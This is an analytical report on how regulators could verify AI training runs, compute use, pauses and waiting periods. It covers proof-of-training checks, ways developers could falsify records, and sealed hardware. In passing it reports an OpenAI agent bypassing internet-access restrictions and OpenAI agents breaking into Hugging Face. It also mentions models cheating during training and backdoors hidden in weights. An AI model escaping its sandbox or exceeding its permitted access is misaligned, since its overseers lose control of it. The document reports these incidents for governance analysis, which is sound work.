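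The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false segment. If it detects one only half the time, 30 checks on a transcript that is 10% false have a 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, chance of detecting nothing, and the inspector needs 59 checks to bring that back below 5%. The developer must also hand over all the hashes before the inspector chooses which segments to check. Otherwise, it could do honest work on only those segments.

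Checking a longer segment takes more computation. If the hypothetical 90-day run on 100,000 chips saved a checkpoint every hour, it would have 2,160 segments, and 300 checks would repeat 14% of the run. That would occupy the whole cluster for twelve and a half days, which a regulator is unlikely to pay for. With a checkpoint every minute, 300 checks would repeat only 0.23% of the run. But a frontier checkpoint may need terabytes of storage, and at 5 terabytes each (an invented figure) the developer would have to keep about 650,000 terabytes.

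*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests a way around this. The inspector picks an hour, the developer repeats that hour on its own machines while saving checkpoints more often, and the inspector picks again from the shorter segments. The developer has already committed to the weights at both ends of the hour, so it has to find a believable path between them. It could squeeze the false part into a single minute and hope the inspector picks another, but the weights would then probably jump suspiciously.

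### Catching a false record with less re-running

Choi and colleagues' main contribution is a set of tests that require little enough computation to apply to every segment. They call the general goal "proof of training data", a procedure that lets a developer convince an inspector which data produced a given set of weights.

Their central test relies on the fact that a language model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on. For each passage, the inspector calculates

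memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the passage

and compares the result before and after the segment in which the developer says it used the passage. If the model really did train on it, memorisation should jump at that point and then slowly fade. The inspector can do this with 1% of the data in each segment. The extra tests cost about 1.3% of the compute of the original run, not counting any segments that the inspector decides to repeat.

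A second safeguard stops the developer from inventing data that would lead to weights it already has. The developer hashes every item of training data and combines the hashes with a random number to make the seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changes one item, the whole order changes, so the declared order no longer matches the pattern of memorisation in the checkpoints.

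For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens, saved 18 checkpoints, and then tried to cheat in four ways:

| Attack | What the false record contained | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | The start of one run joined to the end of another | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier data |
| Interpolation | Invented checkpoints between two real ones | No memorisation of the declared data |
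| Subtraction | Data that the model had never trained on | Too little memorisation, even with only 5% of a segment missing |
| Addition | No mention of extra data | A jump in the weights, confirmed by repeating the segment |

A regulator should worry most about addition attacks, since a developer who hides something has usually done more than it declared. The memorisation test can't detect them because the inspector can't test passages it doesn't know exist. Repeating the segment did expose the extra data, even when it amounted to just 5%, but somebody has to choose the right segment. Choi and colleagues concede that a developer could add a modest amount of data to a few segments without being caught. That wouldn't hide much compute, but it could be enough to teach a model something dangerous.

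They also checked published models with up to a billion parameters and found that the memorisation effect is stronger in larger models. It seems to weaken near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

### What later work has changed

The most relevant demonstration of 2026, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), checks the run while it is happening instead of afterward. A program attached to the training software computes a small mathematical summary of the weights at every update, hashes it, and adds the result to a signed chain of records. The program also repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, while the data and weights are still in memory, so the developer doesn't have to store a huge number of checkpoints. The repeated updates run on the developer's own chips, so the inspector doesn't need a large cluster.

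Liu and Sharma tested this on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest on two H100 GPUs took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The system caught hidden additions of data that the 2023 memorisation test mostly missed. However, Liu and Sharma were testing their own system, and a 19% slowdown would stretch a 90-day run to 107 days, which a frontier company would object to. Still, the main experiment three years earlier used a model one-sixteenth the size of their largest.

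Randomly checking 1% of updates can also miss a small number of false ones. In a run of 100,000 updates, the checks will almost certainly catch a developer that falsifies 1,000, but if it falsifies only 100, there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that they miss them all. A bigger weakness for a regulator is that the fast version depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate this program. That's reasonable for making published research more trustworthy, but a company with billions of dollars at stake might well pay someone to reverse-engineer it.

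*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a fine-tuning system that reduces how much computation an inspector has to repeat. The company records hashes at the boundaries between blocks of the model's layers. A customer can then choose one block and a few training steps, and a protected processor repeats only those, so the checker doesn't need enough machines to hold the entire model.

Cryptographers would like to verify training without repeating any of it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents one that lets a developer commit to a model's weights without showing them, then prove that the model reaches a stated loss on a given text. This could help enforce the limits on pretraining loss that OpenAI proposed, since a company could prove its loss on the regulator's text without handing over the model. According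 to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the computation that proofs like this require doesn't depend on how many steps the training took. But they don't establish how much compute the developer used or what else it trained on, and a developer could pass with a model it had deliberately made worse at predicting text.

Proofs that cover every step of training would verify much more, but they are far too slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, one update of a model with 500 billion parameters would take around 14 hours. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* suggests that developers start with a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and changes only a small add-on to a fixed model.

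### Compute accounting

Even a perfect record of one training run doesn't show whether the developer is using nearby chips for another run it hasn't disclosed. Compute accounting addresses this by checking whether the workloads a data centre declares add up to the chip-hours it had available.

The hypothetical site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. Suppose the company's declaration looks like this:

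| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Frontier training run | 145 |
| Serving customers | 50 |
| Experiments | 15 |
| Unexplained, including repairs and idle time | 6 |

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, so it couldn't fit into the 6 million unexplained chip-hours. But this holds only if the other three entries are true. If the accounts were checked without re-running any of the work, a company could hide such a run by inventing 70 million chip-hours of experiments.

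Together, the two checks put a ceiling on hidden work. If the inspector picks declared chip-hours at random, repeats 300 pieces of work and finds nothing wrong, then at most about 1% of the declared 210 million is likely to be false. That leaves

6 million + 2.1 million = 8.1 million chip-hours

which is enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The inspector can rule out a hidden run at California's threshold with plenty to spare, but can't quite rule out one at the EU's.

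A subtler way to cheat is to report the work accurately but overstate how long it took. If good software could have finished the frontier run in 115 million chip-hours, the company could declare 145 million and use the other 30 million, enough for 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for something else. Every segment the inspector repeated would still pass. The inspector therefore also has to time the segments and know how efficiently the cluster could have run. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They want researchers to be able to predict the best achievable utilisation for a given workload and cluster, and the power it should draw, so that a meter can confirm the total. Honest companies also run inefficient software, so a 20% gap would justify questions but not a penalty.

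For rented chips, an auditor can also compare the customer's declaration with the cloud provider's allocation logs and bills, and so at least has records from two different companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using the provider's logs and bills to verify each customer's total compute.

### How the secrets stay secret

In Shavit's scheme, the developer shares the real data and weights only with a trusted cluster, a small set of machines with no connection to the outside world that both sides have examined and both guard. The developer loads the material, the machines check it against the hashes and repeat the chosen segments, and only the verdict comes out. The cluster can also test the finished model or search the training data for forbidden material. The hard part is getting both sides to trust the same machines. A company and its own government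 could probably do so, but the United States and China would each worry that the other had hidden something in the chips.

Sealed hardware is meant to give the same protection inside an ordinary data centre. Some processors already offer an enclave, a protected area whose contents the machine's owner can't read. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that each chip signs its results using secret numbers burned in by the manufacturer, which also publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. An inspector can then confirm that a genuine chip ran the agreed program. The arrangement fails if the secret numbers leak or the manufacturer mishandles its own keys.

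A stronger version adds a second chip to monitor the first. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure containing an AI chip and a "guarantee processor". The extra processor could compare the contents of the AI chip's memory with the declared workload. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it wipes the secret keys on both chips, and it can also be built to destroy the AI chip.

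Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid needing a processor that both sides have to trust. They build partly on a 2025 Oxford Martin report by Harack and others, which proposed "digital perimeters" that fingerprint a cluster's traffic. In their design, all data entering or leaving the data centre passes through a device that hashes it. A passive glass splitter sends a copy of each outgoing hash to the developer, who can confirm that the inspector receives only hashes. Later the inspector can demand the data behind any hash and have it checked in a secure facility. The device also scrambles details in which a developer might hide information, such as the timing of messages.

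This design is mainly for data centres that serve customers. It wouldn't stop a hidden training run inside the building, but it would make it hard to get the finished model out without leaving a record. It would do less to deter a company that wanted to use the model only inside that building.

Someone also has to judge whether the declared code is acceptable, because re-running it proves only that it leads from one checkpoint to the next. A human inspector who reads the code would learn the developer's secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers instead having an AI system that both sides trust read the confidential material. The system would answer an agreed question, such as whether the run included more reinforcement learning than the rules allow, and reveal nothing else. This would be very useful, but each side would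 have to believe that the other hadn't tampered with the system, and the developer could write code to mislead it.

At some sites, an inspector can avoid seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting bandwidth, the amount of data that can pass between groups of chips per second. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections and a very slow one to everything else. The slow connection could still carry text to customers. If the group produces 100,000 tokens a second and each takes 200 bytes to send, it needs 20 megabytes a second. To train a model with 500 billion parameters together with other groups in the usual way, it would have to exchange about a terabyte at every step. That would take around 14 hours over the same connection, while a step normally takes about a second.

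A group of 128 H100s working alone could do about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, well below any current legal threshold. The limit can't apply to a cluster that has permission to train a frontier model. Training methods that need less communication also keep improving, so a limit that was tight enough in 2024 may be too loose in 2027.

### When honest machines disagree

Two computers can do the same training and get slightly different weights, because chips round their results and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds back to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds 100, it gets 101. Thousands of chips adding billions of numbers won't always add them in the same order, and the differences build up from step to step.

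Inspectors therefore have to accept a result that is merely close. Choi and colleagues measure the error as

error = distance between the two results ÷ average distance the weights moved

so if the weights moved by 10 units during the segment and the re-run ended 0.2 units away from the declared checkpoint, the error is 2%. Where to draw the line is a matter of experience. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for customers who pay someone else to train their model, has the customer publish a limit based on earlier measurements, and the trainer gets paid only if every sampled interval falls within it.

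That rule could lead a regulator to accuse honest trainers. If an honest segment fails one time in 1,000, then 300 checks will produce at least one failure about 26% of the time, so a regulator should rerun a failed segment before accusing anyone. A generous limit could instead let dishonest trainers pass. Choi and colleagues admit that their tests can't detect very small changes to the weights, which a developer could use to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves.

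The best remedy is probably to repeat the work on the same kind of machine with exactly the same program. Liu and Sharma do this by capturing the compiled program that the chips run for each update and replaying it on the spot. It is less clear how well this would work across 100,000 chips, some of which fail and drop out during a run.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the largest gap in these methods. A developer can commit to all the pretraining data before the run begins, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own training data by attempting tasks, so nobody can know that data in advance. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, and Shavit had already noted the same difficulty.

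A large run of this kind also has many parts that affect one another. Some chips run copies of the model that attempt tasks, others score the attempts, and others update the weights. The copies may run code or search the web, and a search may return different results when the inspector repeats it a month later. Some copies may still be using old weights when the update begins.

A developer could make such a run easier to check by logging every attempt, score, and reply from an outside tool, along with the version of the weights each copy was using. An inspector could then test the parts separately, by repeating an update from the logged attempts or repeating an attempt from the logged weights and random seed. This seems workable in principle, but it requires a lot of logging, and the developer could still choose which attempts to keep. Liu and Sharma's system can in theory cover any self-contained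 update to the weights, but they tested it only on pretraining.

This is a serious limitation, because much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning. Compute accounting is the more dependable half of the scheme for that stage, because an inspector who can't confirm exactly what the model learned can still add up the chip-hours used to train it.

### Tampering with the chips

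Shavit assumes that a determined developer can defeat the security features of a chip it physically owns. His scheme relies on most such attacks causing damage that is hard to hide, and on inspectors eventually picking one of the damaged chips. The packaging therefore only has to show that someone has tampered with the chip. Ansari also argues for this standard, which nuclear inspectors already use, rather than for hardware that nobody can break into.

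*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Seals that show tampering are useful where inspectors can visit and a short delay does no harm. If the misuse has to stop at once, the enclosure itself must disable the chip. The report also warns that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, so an inspector shouldn't rely on an intact seal alone.

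An attack in the factory is harder to deal with. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a very capable opponent who interferes with a chip's design or manufacture. Nobody can repair such a flaw after the chip has left the factory. A company like Anthropic or OpenAI is unlikely to tamper with the manufacture of chips it buys from Nvidia, but a state with its own chip industry might tamper with the chips it makes.

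Many older chips still in use lack the features that Shavit's scheme needs, and their owners also use them for things like climate models, which have no weights to fingerprint. Shavit expected that some chips would have to stay exempt at first, and each exempt chip adds to the unexplained hours in the accounts.

### What could be built now?

Scher and Thiergart think that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement quite soon if they wanted to badly enough, because inspectors with good access can often make up for missing technology. They also say that most of the methods they cover need years of research first. The estimates differ a lot from one part to another:

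| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Inspectors and cameras | Permission to enter |
| Bandwidth limits | Network equipment that needs minor changes | Physical access, and a limit that works against newer training methods |
| Re-running segments | A demonstration with 2 billion parameters | Tests at frontier scale, and a method for reinforcement learning |
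| Trusted cluster | Designs | Machines that both sides can guard and accept |
| Traffic fingerprints | A design | A few months' work by a small team for a demonstration device |
| Sealed guarantee processor | Designs | Less than two years to design and test one version, by a 2024 estimate |
| Compute meter on the chip | Counters meant for finding faults | 18 months to 4 years of work, then about 4 years to spread |
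| Confidential review by AI | General-purpose models | One to four years, by a 2024 estimate |

Scher and Thiergart published the two 2024 estimates in November of that year, so if work on the guarantee processor had started then, it should be ready by now. But in April 2026, Ansari relayed an assessment that no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms existed. These figures are better read as the time needed once somebody pays for the work.

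Ansari also notes that the H100 already has counters that record its operations. But firmware can access them, and Nvidia designed them for debugging, so they would work only if the company was cooperative and not trying to cheat.

Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful. They found a plausible answer to every practical obstacle they identified, but expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on the open problems. The work they list includes developing tests for code and data that a developer has designed to fool whoever does a re-run, building small clusters that two parties can guard together, and running pilot projects with companies.

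A domestic regulator could begin with a much simpler version, because an embedded evaluator who is already allowed to see the code doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof or a glass splitter. The evaluator could compare the job records with the chip-hours available, choose a few dozen segments of a pretraining run, and watch the company's engineers repeat them on machines that the evaluator has checked. The company could still cheat by tampering with those machines, but it would have to do so in front of an evaluator who knows what to look for.

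Developers can also take the first step before anyone has settled the rest of the verification process. Shavit suggested that companies publish hashed transcripts of their large runs, which costs little apart from storage and reveals nothing about the model. If a regulator gets the power to inspect in 2028, it could check a run from 2027 against a record that the developer can no longer change.

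## How can a pause, a waiting period or a release date be checked?

Records of a training run can show what a company did, but checking many promises about timing means confirming that the company didn't do something. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one. Anyone can check the pause in releases by looking at what Anthropic sells. Evidence of the internal delay exists only in Anthropic's own systems, and the word "full" suggests that some staff may have been using the model during the delay.

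A company can hide a release for a while if it gives the model to a few customers under a confidentiality agreement. But each of those customers knows the date, as does any cloud provider that serves the model. If a company promises not to release a model before 1 March, a single customer who had access in February can show that the company broke its promise.

A pause is harder to check because one job record can disprove it, but to confirm it an inspector has to search every cluster's records for the whole period. The inspector also needs some reason to think those records are complete, and has to know which models and activities the company says it stopped and on what dates the pause began and ended. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show how much of this information a public statement can leave out.

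### What OpenAI stopped in September

On 20 September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's restrictions on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI later decided to pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Tool use means letting a model do things like execute code. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested its defences further.

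It isn't clear whether "with tool-use" applies to all three activities or only to inference. If it applies to all three, pretraining could have continued, because a model doesn't use tools while it learns to predict text. OpenAI's statement about the end of the pause fits this reading. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company saying it had resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference", with no mention of pretraining. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI may not have listed everything. The phrase "internal inference" also suggests that customers could use the released models throughout the pause.

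The length of the pause is also uncertain. Training resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. But OpenAI stopped only one run that day. The wider pause began after that and by 27 September, when Business Standard reported it, so it lasted between four and 11 days. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed, 22 days after it did.

Nobody outside the company seems to have publicly confirmed any of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research published a review of OpenAI's internal safeguards on 22 October. The review came from a pilot earlier in the year and doesn't appear to have covered the pause. The two organisations said they hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they found. OpenAI used teams of its own AI agents to test the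 repaired research environment, then decided for itself that it could resume training.

The pause probably happened. OpenAI announced it while admitting to an embarrassing failure, and many of its researchers would have noticed if their jobs had kept running. It is much less clear how much work stopped.

### Where the chips go during a pause

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment", according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That wording excludes models built only for research. Smaller training runs continued while the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued.

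On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra further because of the model's hacking skills. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows what happened to the chips it was using for reinforcement learning. Over the next week, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. If Astra-class work had A chips before the restrictions and other work had B, then

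0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

and B was about 2.9 times A. So out of every 1,000 chips, Astra-class models went from about 255 to 104, while other models went from about 745 to 873. The total fell only to about 977.

A power meter would probably miss a 2% drop. The pattern of power use over time wouldn't help much either, because the chips were still doing reinforcement learning, just on different models. To check a restriction on particular models, an inspector needs chip-hours broken down by model and project. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its percentages, even though they are fairly awkward given that it had just publicly said it was slowing down.

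Even those figures don't show what the work was for. OpenAI says most of the Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August, measured by chips, were meant to test its safety and security improvements. An inspector would also want to know the purpose of the rest.

The public heard about the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended. In July, OpenAI had likewise disclosed a pause in staff access to a long-running model only after restoring limited access. But OpenAI announced the hold on the largest reinforcement learning run while it was still in force, and restarted the run ten days later.

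A regulator should ask for notice when a pause begins and again a few days before it ends. An evaluator who is told at the start can watch the job queue and ask about exceptions as managers grant them, instead of having to rely on records and memories afterwards.

### Anthropic's 14 days

The rule Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 restricts how it uses a finished model. The Straits Times reports that the company will wait 14 days before deploying any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to the plan, adds that the rule covers newly trained models that advance the frontier and exempts safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend it. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as first steps that the company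 hopes to formalise, so the wording may still change.

The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build better ones still. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If every model has to wait W days before it can help build the next, there can be at most

365 ÷ W

such generations a year, even if AI could do all the research and training instantly. A 14-day wait allows 26 generations, a 60-day wait allows six, and a 90-day wait allows four. Training a frontier model still takes weeks or months, so 14 days makes little difference today. It would matter much more if AI made the rest of the cycle very short.

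A longer wait also gives outsiders time to study the model. METR's autumn review of Anthropic took 78 days, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one.

Brivael Le Pogam, the cofounder of an AI video start-up, objects that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure, since Amodei doesn't explain who would control the officials. He has a point about extensions, because an agency that could extend the wait indefinitely could turn it into a ban. A law could limit the number of extensions and require written reasons from the agency.

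Anthropic's staff can still use a new model for many purposes during the 14 days, so heavy use on day three doesn't prove a breach. An evaluator has to find out what the model was doing. For each call, a useful log would record the time, the exact model version, the person or program that made the call, the project, and any files the model changed. If the new model edited training code for someone on the pretraining team, the evaluator should ask about it.

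Much of this information probably exists already. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, a figure the company could hardly know without some record of what Claude wrote. If that record includes the model's version, an evaluator could search the training code for anything the new model wrote in its first 14 days.

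Nobody could read all the logs. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* reports Anthropic's statement that it has about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering. If each did ten tasks a day (an invented figure), they would produce 4.2 million task records in 14 days. If 1% of the tasks broke the rule, a random sample of a few hundred would probably include a breach, but the evaluator would still have to recognise it. Starting with the tasks that changed training code would help.

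Anthropic could make a waiting period much easier to check by restricting access to the model during the wait. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. It could keep each new model on such a cluster for 14 days and admit only safety staff named on a list. An evaluator could check the list, then try to log in from an account that isn't on it.

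### Who could collect the evidence now?

Five kinds of evidence would go a long way towards settling both cases:

| Evidence | For OpenAI's September pause | For Anthropic's 14-day rule | Who could collect it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job records | Whether any paused training or evaluation kept running | When the developer finished the new model, and when work on the next one began | Company staff; probably METR at Anthropic |
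| Logs of who called which model | Whether staff or programs used the paused models with tools | Whether capability teams used the new model too early | Company staff; probably METR at Anthropic |
| Samples of outputs, matched to declared uses | Whether work that continued under an exception was really exempt | Whether "safety" sessions were really about safety | Company staff; METR at Anthropic if its access covers them |
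| Chip-hours by project | Where the freed chips went | Whether safety projects suddenly grew | Company staff; cloud providers see only each customer's total |
| Staff interviews | What managers told people to stop, and when | Whether the new model's ideas reached other teams | METR at Anthropic; at OpenAI, outsiders whom it invites or staff choose to talk to |

The table's entries for METR are guesses based on its general access to Anthropic's systems, because the public descriptions of that access don't cover job records or call logs. At OpenAI, outside assessors were still negotiating their contracts in October, so nobody outside the company appears to have had standing access during the September pause. An assessor could still check the pause later if OpenAI keeps the records.

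Regulators have less evidence. None seems to receive any of the five kinds routinely, and even California's internal-use summaries don't have to include logs.

An evaluator would need several of these checks, because each misses something. Chip-hours are good for finding a large training run but wouldn't reveal that a model had rewritten ten lines of important code. Call logs would show the rewrite, unless someone used a copy of the model on a machine that isn't in the logs. An employee might know about that machine. If someone relabelled the new model as an old one, re-running a logged request on the declared version should give an answer noticeably different from the logged one.

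### When does training end?

A waiting period needs a starting date, and "when training ends" is a poor one. The hypothetical developer from earlier spends 90 days on pretraining and 60 days on further training. If a 14-day wait starts at the end of pretraining, it runs out 46 days before the finished model exists. If it starts when all training is over, the company could start using a nearly finished version on day 140 and argue that the rule doesn't apply yet. A developer that keeps updating its model may never reach a clear end of training.

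Starting the wait at "deployment" has a similar problem. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for practical work. But OpenAI already trains, tests and uses models in sealed-off environments during the research stage. If a law counted only deployment, a developer could perhaps use a model for weeks of research on its successor before the wait began.

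A waiting period would be better tied to a saved version of the model. The developer would freeze the weights and give an evaluator their hash, and the wait would start that day. Until the wait ended, no one would be allowed to use that version for capability work. A developer that put off freezing a version would only delay its own use of it.

The rule would have to make an exception for a model's own reinforcement learning, or it would forbid a normal part of training. But the developer could include a training task that asks the model to speed up the developer's real training code, and then keep the answer. The exception should let the developer use the model's attempts at these tasks only to train that model.

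### When is a model new?

Developers also need to know which changes to a model start a new waiting period. If every small repair started one, a company could never use an up-to-date model for research. But the rule shouldn't depend only on the model's name, because a company could then gradually replace the whole model under the old name without waiting.

A capability score could be used to decide whether a model is new enough to require a waiting period. Suppose a model counts as new when it scores at least five points higher than the previous version. A company could make four updates of four points each and gain 16 points, more than a year's progress at the frontier's recent rate on Epoch AI's index, without ever waiting. If each version were instead compared with the last one that completed a wait, the second update would be eight points ahead and would have to wait.

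"Advances the frontier" could mean improving on the company's own best model or on the best in the world. If it means the world's best, a company slightly behind its rivals would never have to wait, even if its own models were improving very quickly. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A law would have to make clear whether those releases would require four waits or one.

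### Where does safety research become capability research?

Some research counts as both safety and capability work. OpenAI's list of alignment work from August includes improving its reward models, the programs that score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, so that they detect unsafe behaviour better. A reward model that is harder to fool also makes training more effective, because the model being trained has to solve the task to score well. The broad definition that Westover and Sheffield favour might count this as capability research, though the team doing it would probably call it safety research, with some justification.

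Chip-hours can show when a developer may be applying the label "safety" too broadly. According to Reporter.gr, Anthropic recently put about 6% of its research and development compute into safety. If the share labelled "safety" rose to 20% in a new model's first 14 days and fell back on day 15, an evaluator should ask why. The rise might be legitimate, since a new model needs a lot of safety testing.

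Checking where a project's results go may be more useful than checking what the project is called. If the new model helps write a test report or finds a gap in the company's monitoring, the results can stay with the safety team. But results that go into the training code for the next model may well make that model more capable.

### How to keep the rule and defeat its purpose

Suppose a law barred developers from using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models until 60 days after the new model's training ends, but exempted safety research. A hypothetical company finishes training Model K on 1 March. Its safety team asks K to study why models cheat during training. K designs a better scorer, finds 30 errors in the training code and writes a report.

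The company then gives the report to Model J, an older model that completed its wait long ago. J makes the changes, and the company starts to pretrain Model L with the improved code on 1 April, before K's wait ends on 30 April.

An evaluator could have complete and honest logs and still find no breach of the waiting period's wording. Every session with K was safety research, and K never touched L's code. Yet K helped build its successor within a month, which the wait was supposed to prevent. thezvi has a similar worry about mandatory risk reports, because he doesn't know how to specify one that an unwilling company couldn't easily game.

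A tighter rule could say:

- The wait starts when an evaluator receives the hash of a frozen version, and no one may use that version for capability work before the wait ends.
- Until then, nothing the model produces may enter the code, data or design of another model, even if a person or an older model carries it over.
- The developer must list exempt safety projects in advance, with the staff, the chip-hours and the permitted uses of the results.
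- The developer may make urgent security repairs at once, but must log them and show them to the evaluator within two days.

Under this version, the company would break the rule as soon as J put K's corrections into L's training code. The evaluator could look for this by comparing March's code changes with K's saved outputs, and by asking the engineers where the ideas came from. People would still be the hardest to police, because a researcher who has read K's report can't forget it. If she suggests the same improvement in a meeting, it may be impossible to tell whether she would have thought of it anyway.

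However, the tighter rule would also hold back K's safety improvements. If the company started L on 1 April without the better scorer, L might be more likely to cheat than under the looser rule. The company could avoid this by waiting until May, but the rule wouldn't require it to.

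## How does verification differ from the secret knowledge sought in wartime?

An evaluator can compare a company's code with a model's saved outputs only if the company gives the evaluator access. A rival government can't count on getting access, but it can spy. Suppose American intelligence officers read a hacked email account and learn that a Chinese laboratory will start a large training run in March. This information may be as accurate as anything an inspector could find. But China doesn't know that the United States has it, and American officials can't explain how they know without losing access to the account.

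States also watch each other with their own satellites, radars and listening posts, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. These methods lie somewhere between espionage and inspection:

| | Wartime espionage | National technical means under a treaty | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the observed side know? | Not if it works | Yes, though not exactly what the other side can see | Yes |
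| Does it consent? | No | It agrees not to interfere | Yes, within agreed limits |
| Who receives the finding? | A few officials on one side | The state that owns the equipment | Both sides, or an international body |
| Can they show it to others? | Rarely, because this could expose the source | Sometimes, often with details removed | Usually, subject to confidentiality rules |
| What is it mainly for? | Gaining an advantage | Some of each | Reassurance |

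For two states to hold back from a training run, each has to know that the other is holding back and would notice cheating. A spy can tell one government that its rival is holding back, but a rival that doesn't know it is being watched has no extra reason to hold back and gets no credit for doing so.

### Two atomic secrets of the Second World War

Soviet intelligence followed the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, closely enough to learn when the first test was due. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave his courier a detailed account of the plutonium bomb in June 1945 and told him to expect a test in July. The test took place on 16 July. Eight days later, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and Stalin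 showed little surprise.

The Soviet Union used what its spies had learned to catch up. Its first bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American design, and Holloway estimates that espionage saved it a year or two. Moscow couldn't ask for limits on a project it wasn't supposed to know about, and Washington had no reason to restrain itself for Moscow's sake because it hadn't noticed the spying. Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, worried that the Americans had planted false information. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, couldn't tell most of his colleagues where some of his ideas came from.

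The Allies made the opposite mistake and raced against a German bomb that was nowhere near completion. German officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, as the historian Mark Walker shows in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). In late 1943 the Americans set up Alsos, a mission of soldiers and scientists that followed the advancing Allied armies. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, did not conclude that Germany was far from a bomb until November 1944, after he read papers that a German physicist had left in Strasbourg. In April 1945 the mission reached the last German reactor experiment, which had never sustained a chain reaction.

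This discovery didn't slow the American project. In his memoir *Alsos* (1947), Goudsmit recalls telling an American officer it was wonderful that the United States wouldn't have to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, and later said he had lost his reason for being there once he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project.

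Better procedures probably couldn't have helped in either case. Germany had no reason to admit weakness during the war, and the Allies wouldn't have believed such an admission. Verification is useful only when both sides would rather have a limit that holds than a race, and enemies trying to destroy each other rarely agree on limits. The German case is still a useful warning for AI, because a government that overestimates its rival may hurry for years to beat a project that doesn't exist.

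### Schedules that rivals have agreed to exchange

In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the payload should land. It stays valid for four days, so a short weather delay doesn't require a new notice. The same kind of notice would work for AI training runs, though it would need to stay valid for weeks.

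Each side can check these notices with satellites and radars that can detect a launch within minutes, so a missing notice would be obvious. For the same reason, a notice reveals little that the other side wouldn't soon learn anyway. No country has an equivalent warning system for training runs, so a state that received a schedule of them would need other evidence to tell whether the schedule was complete.

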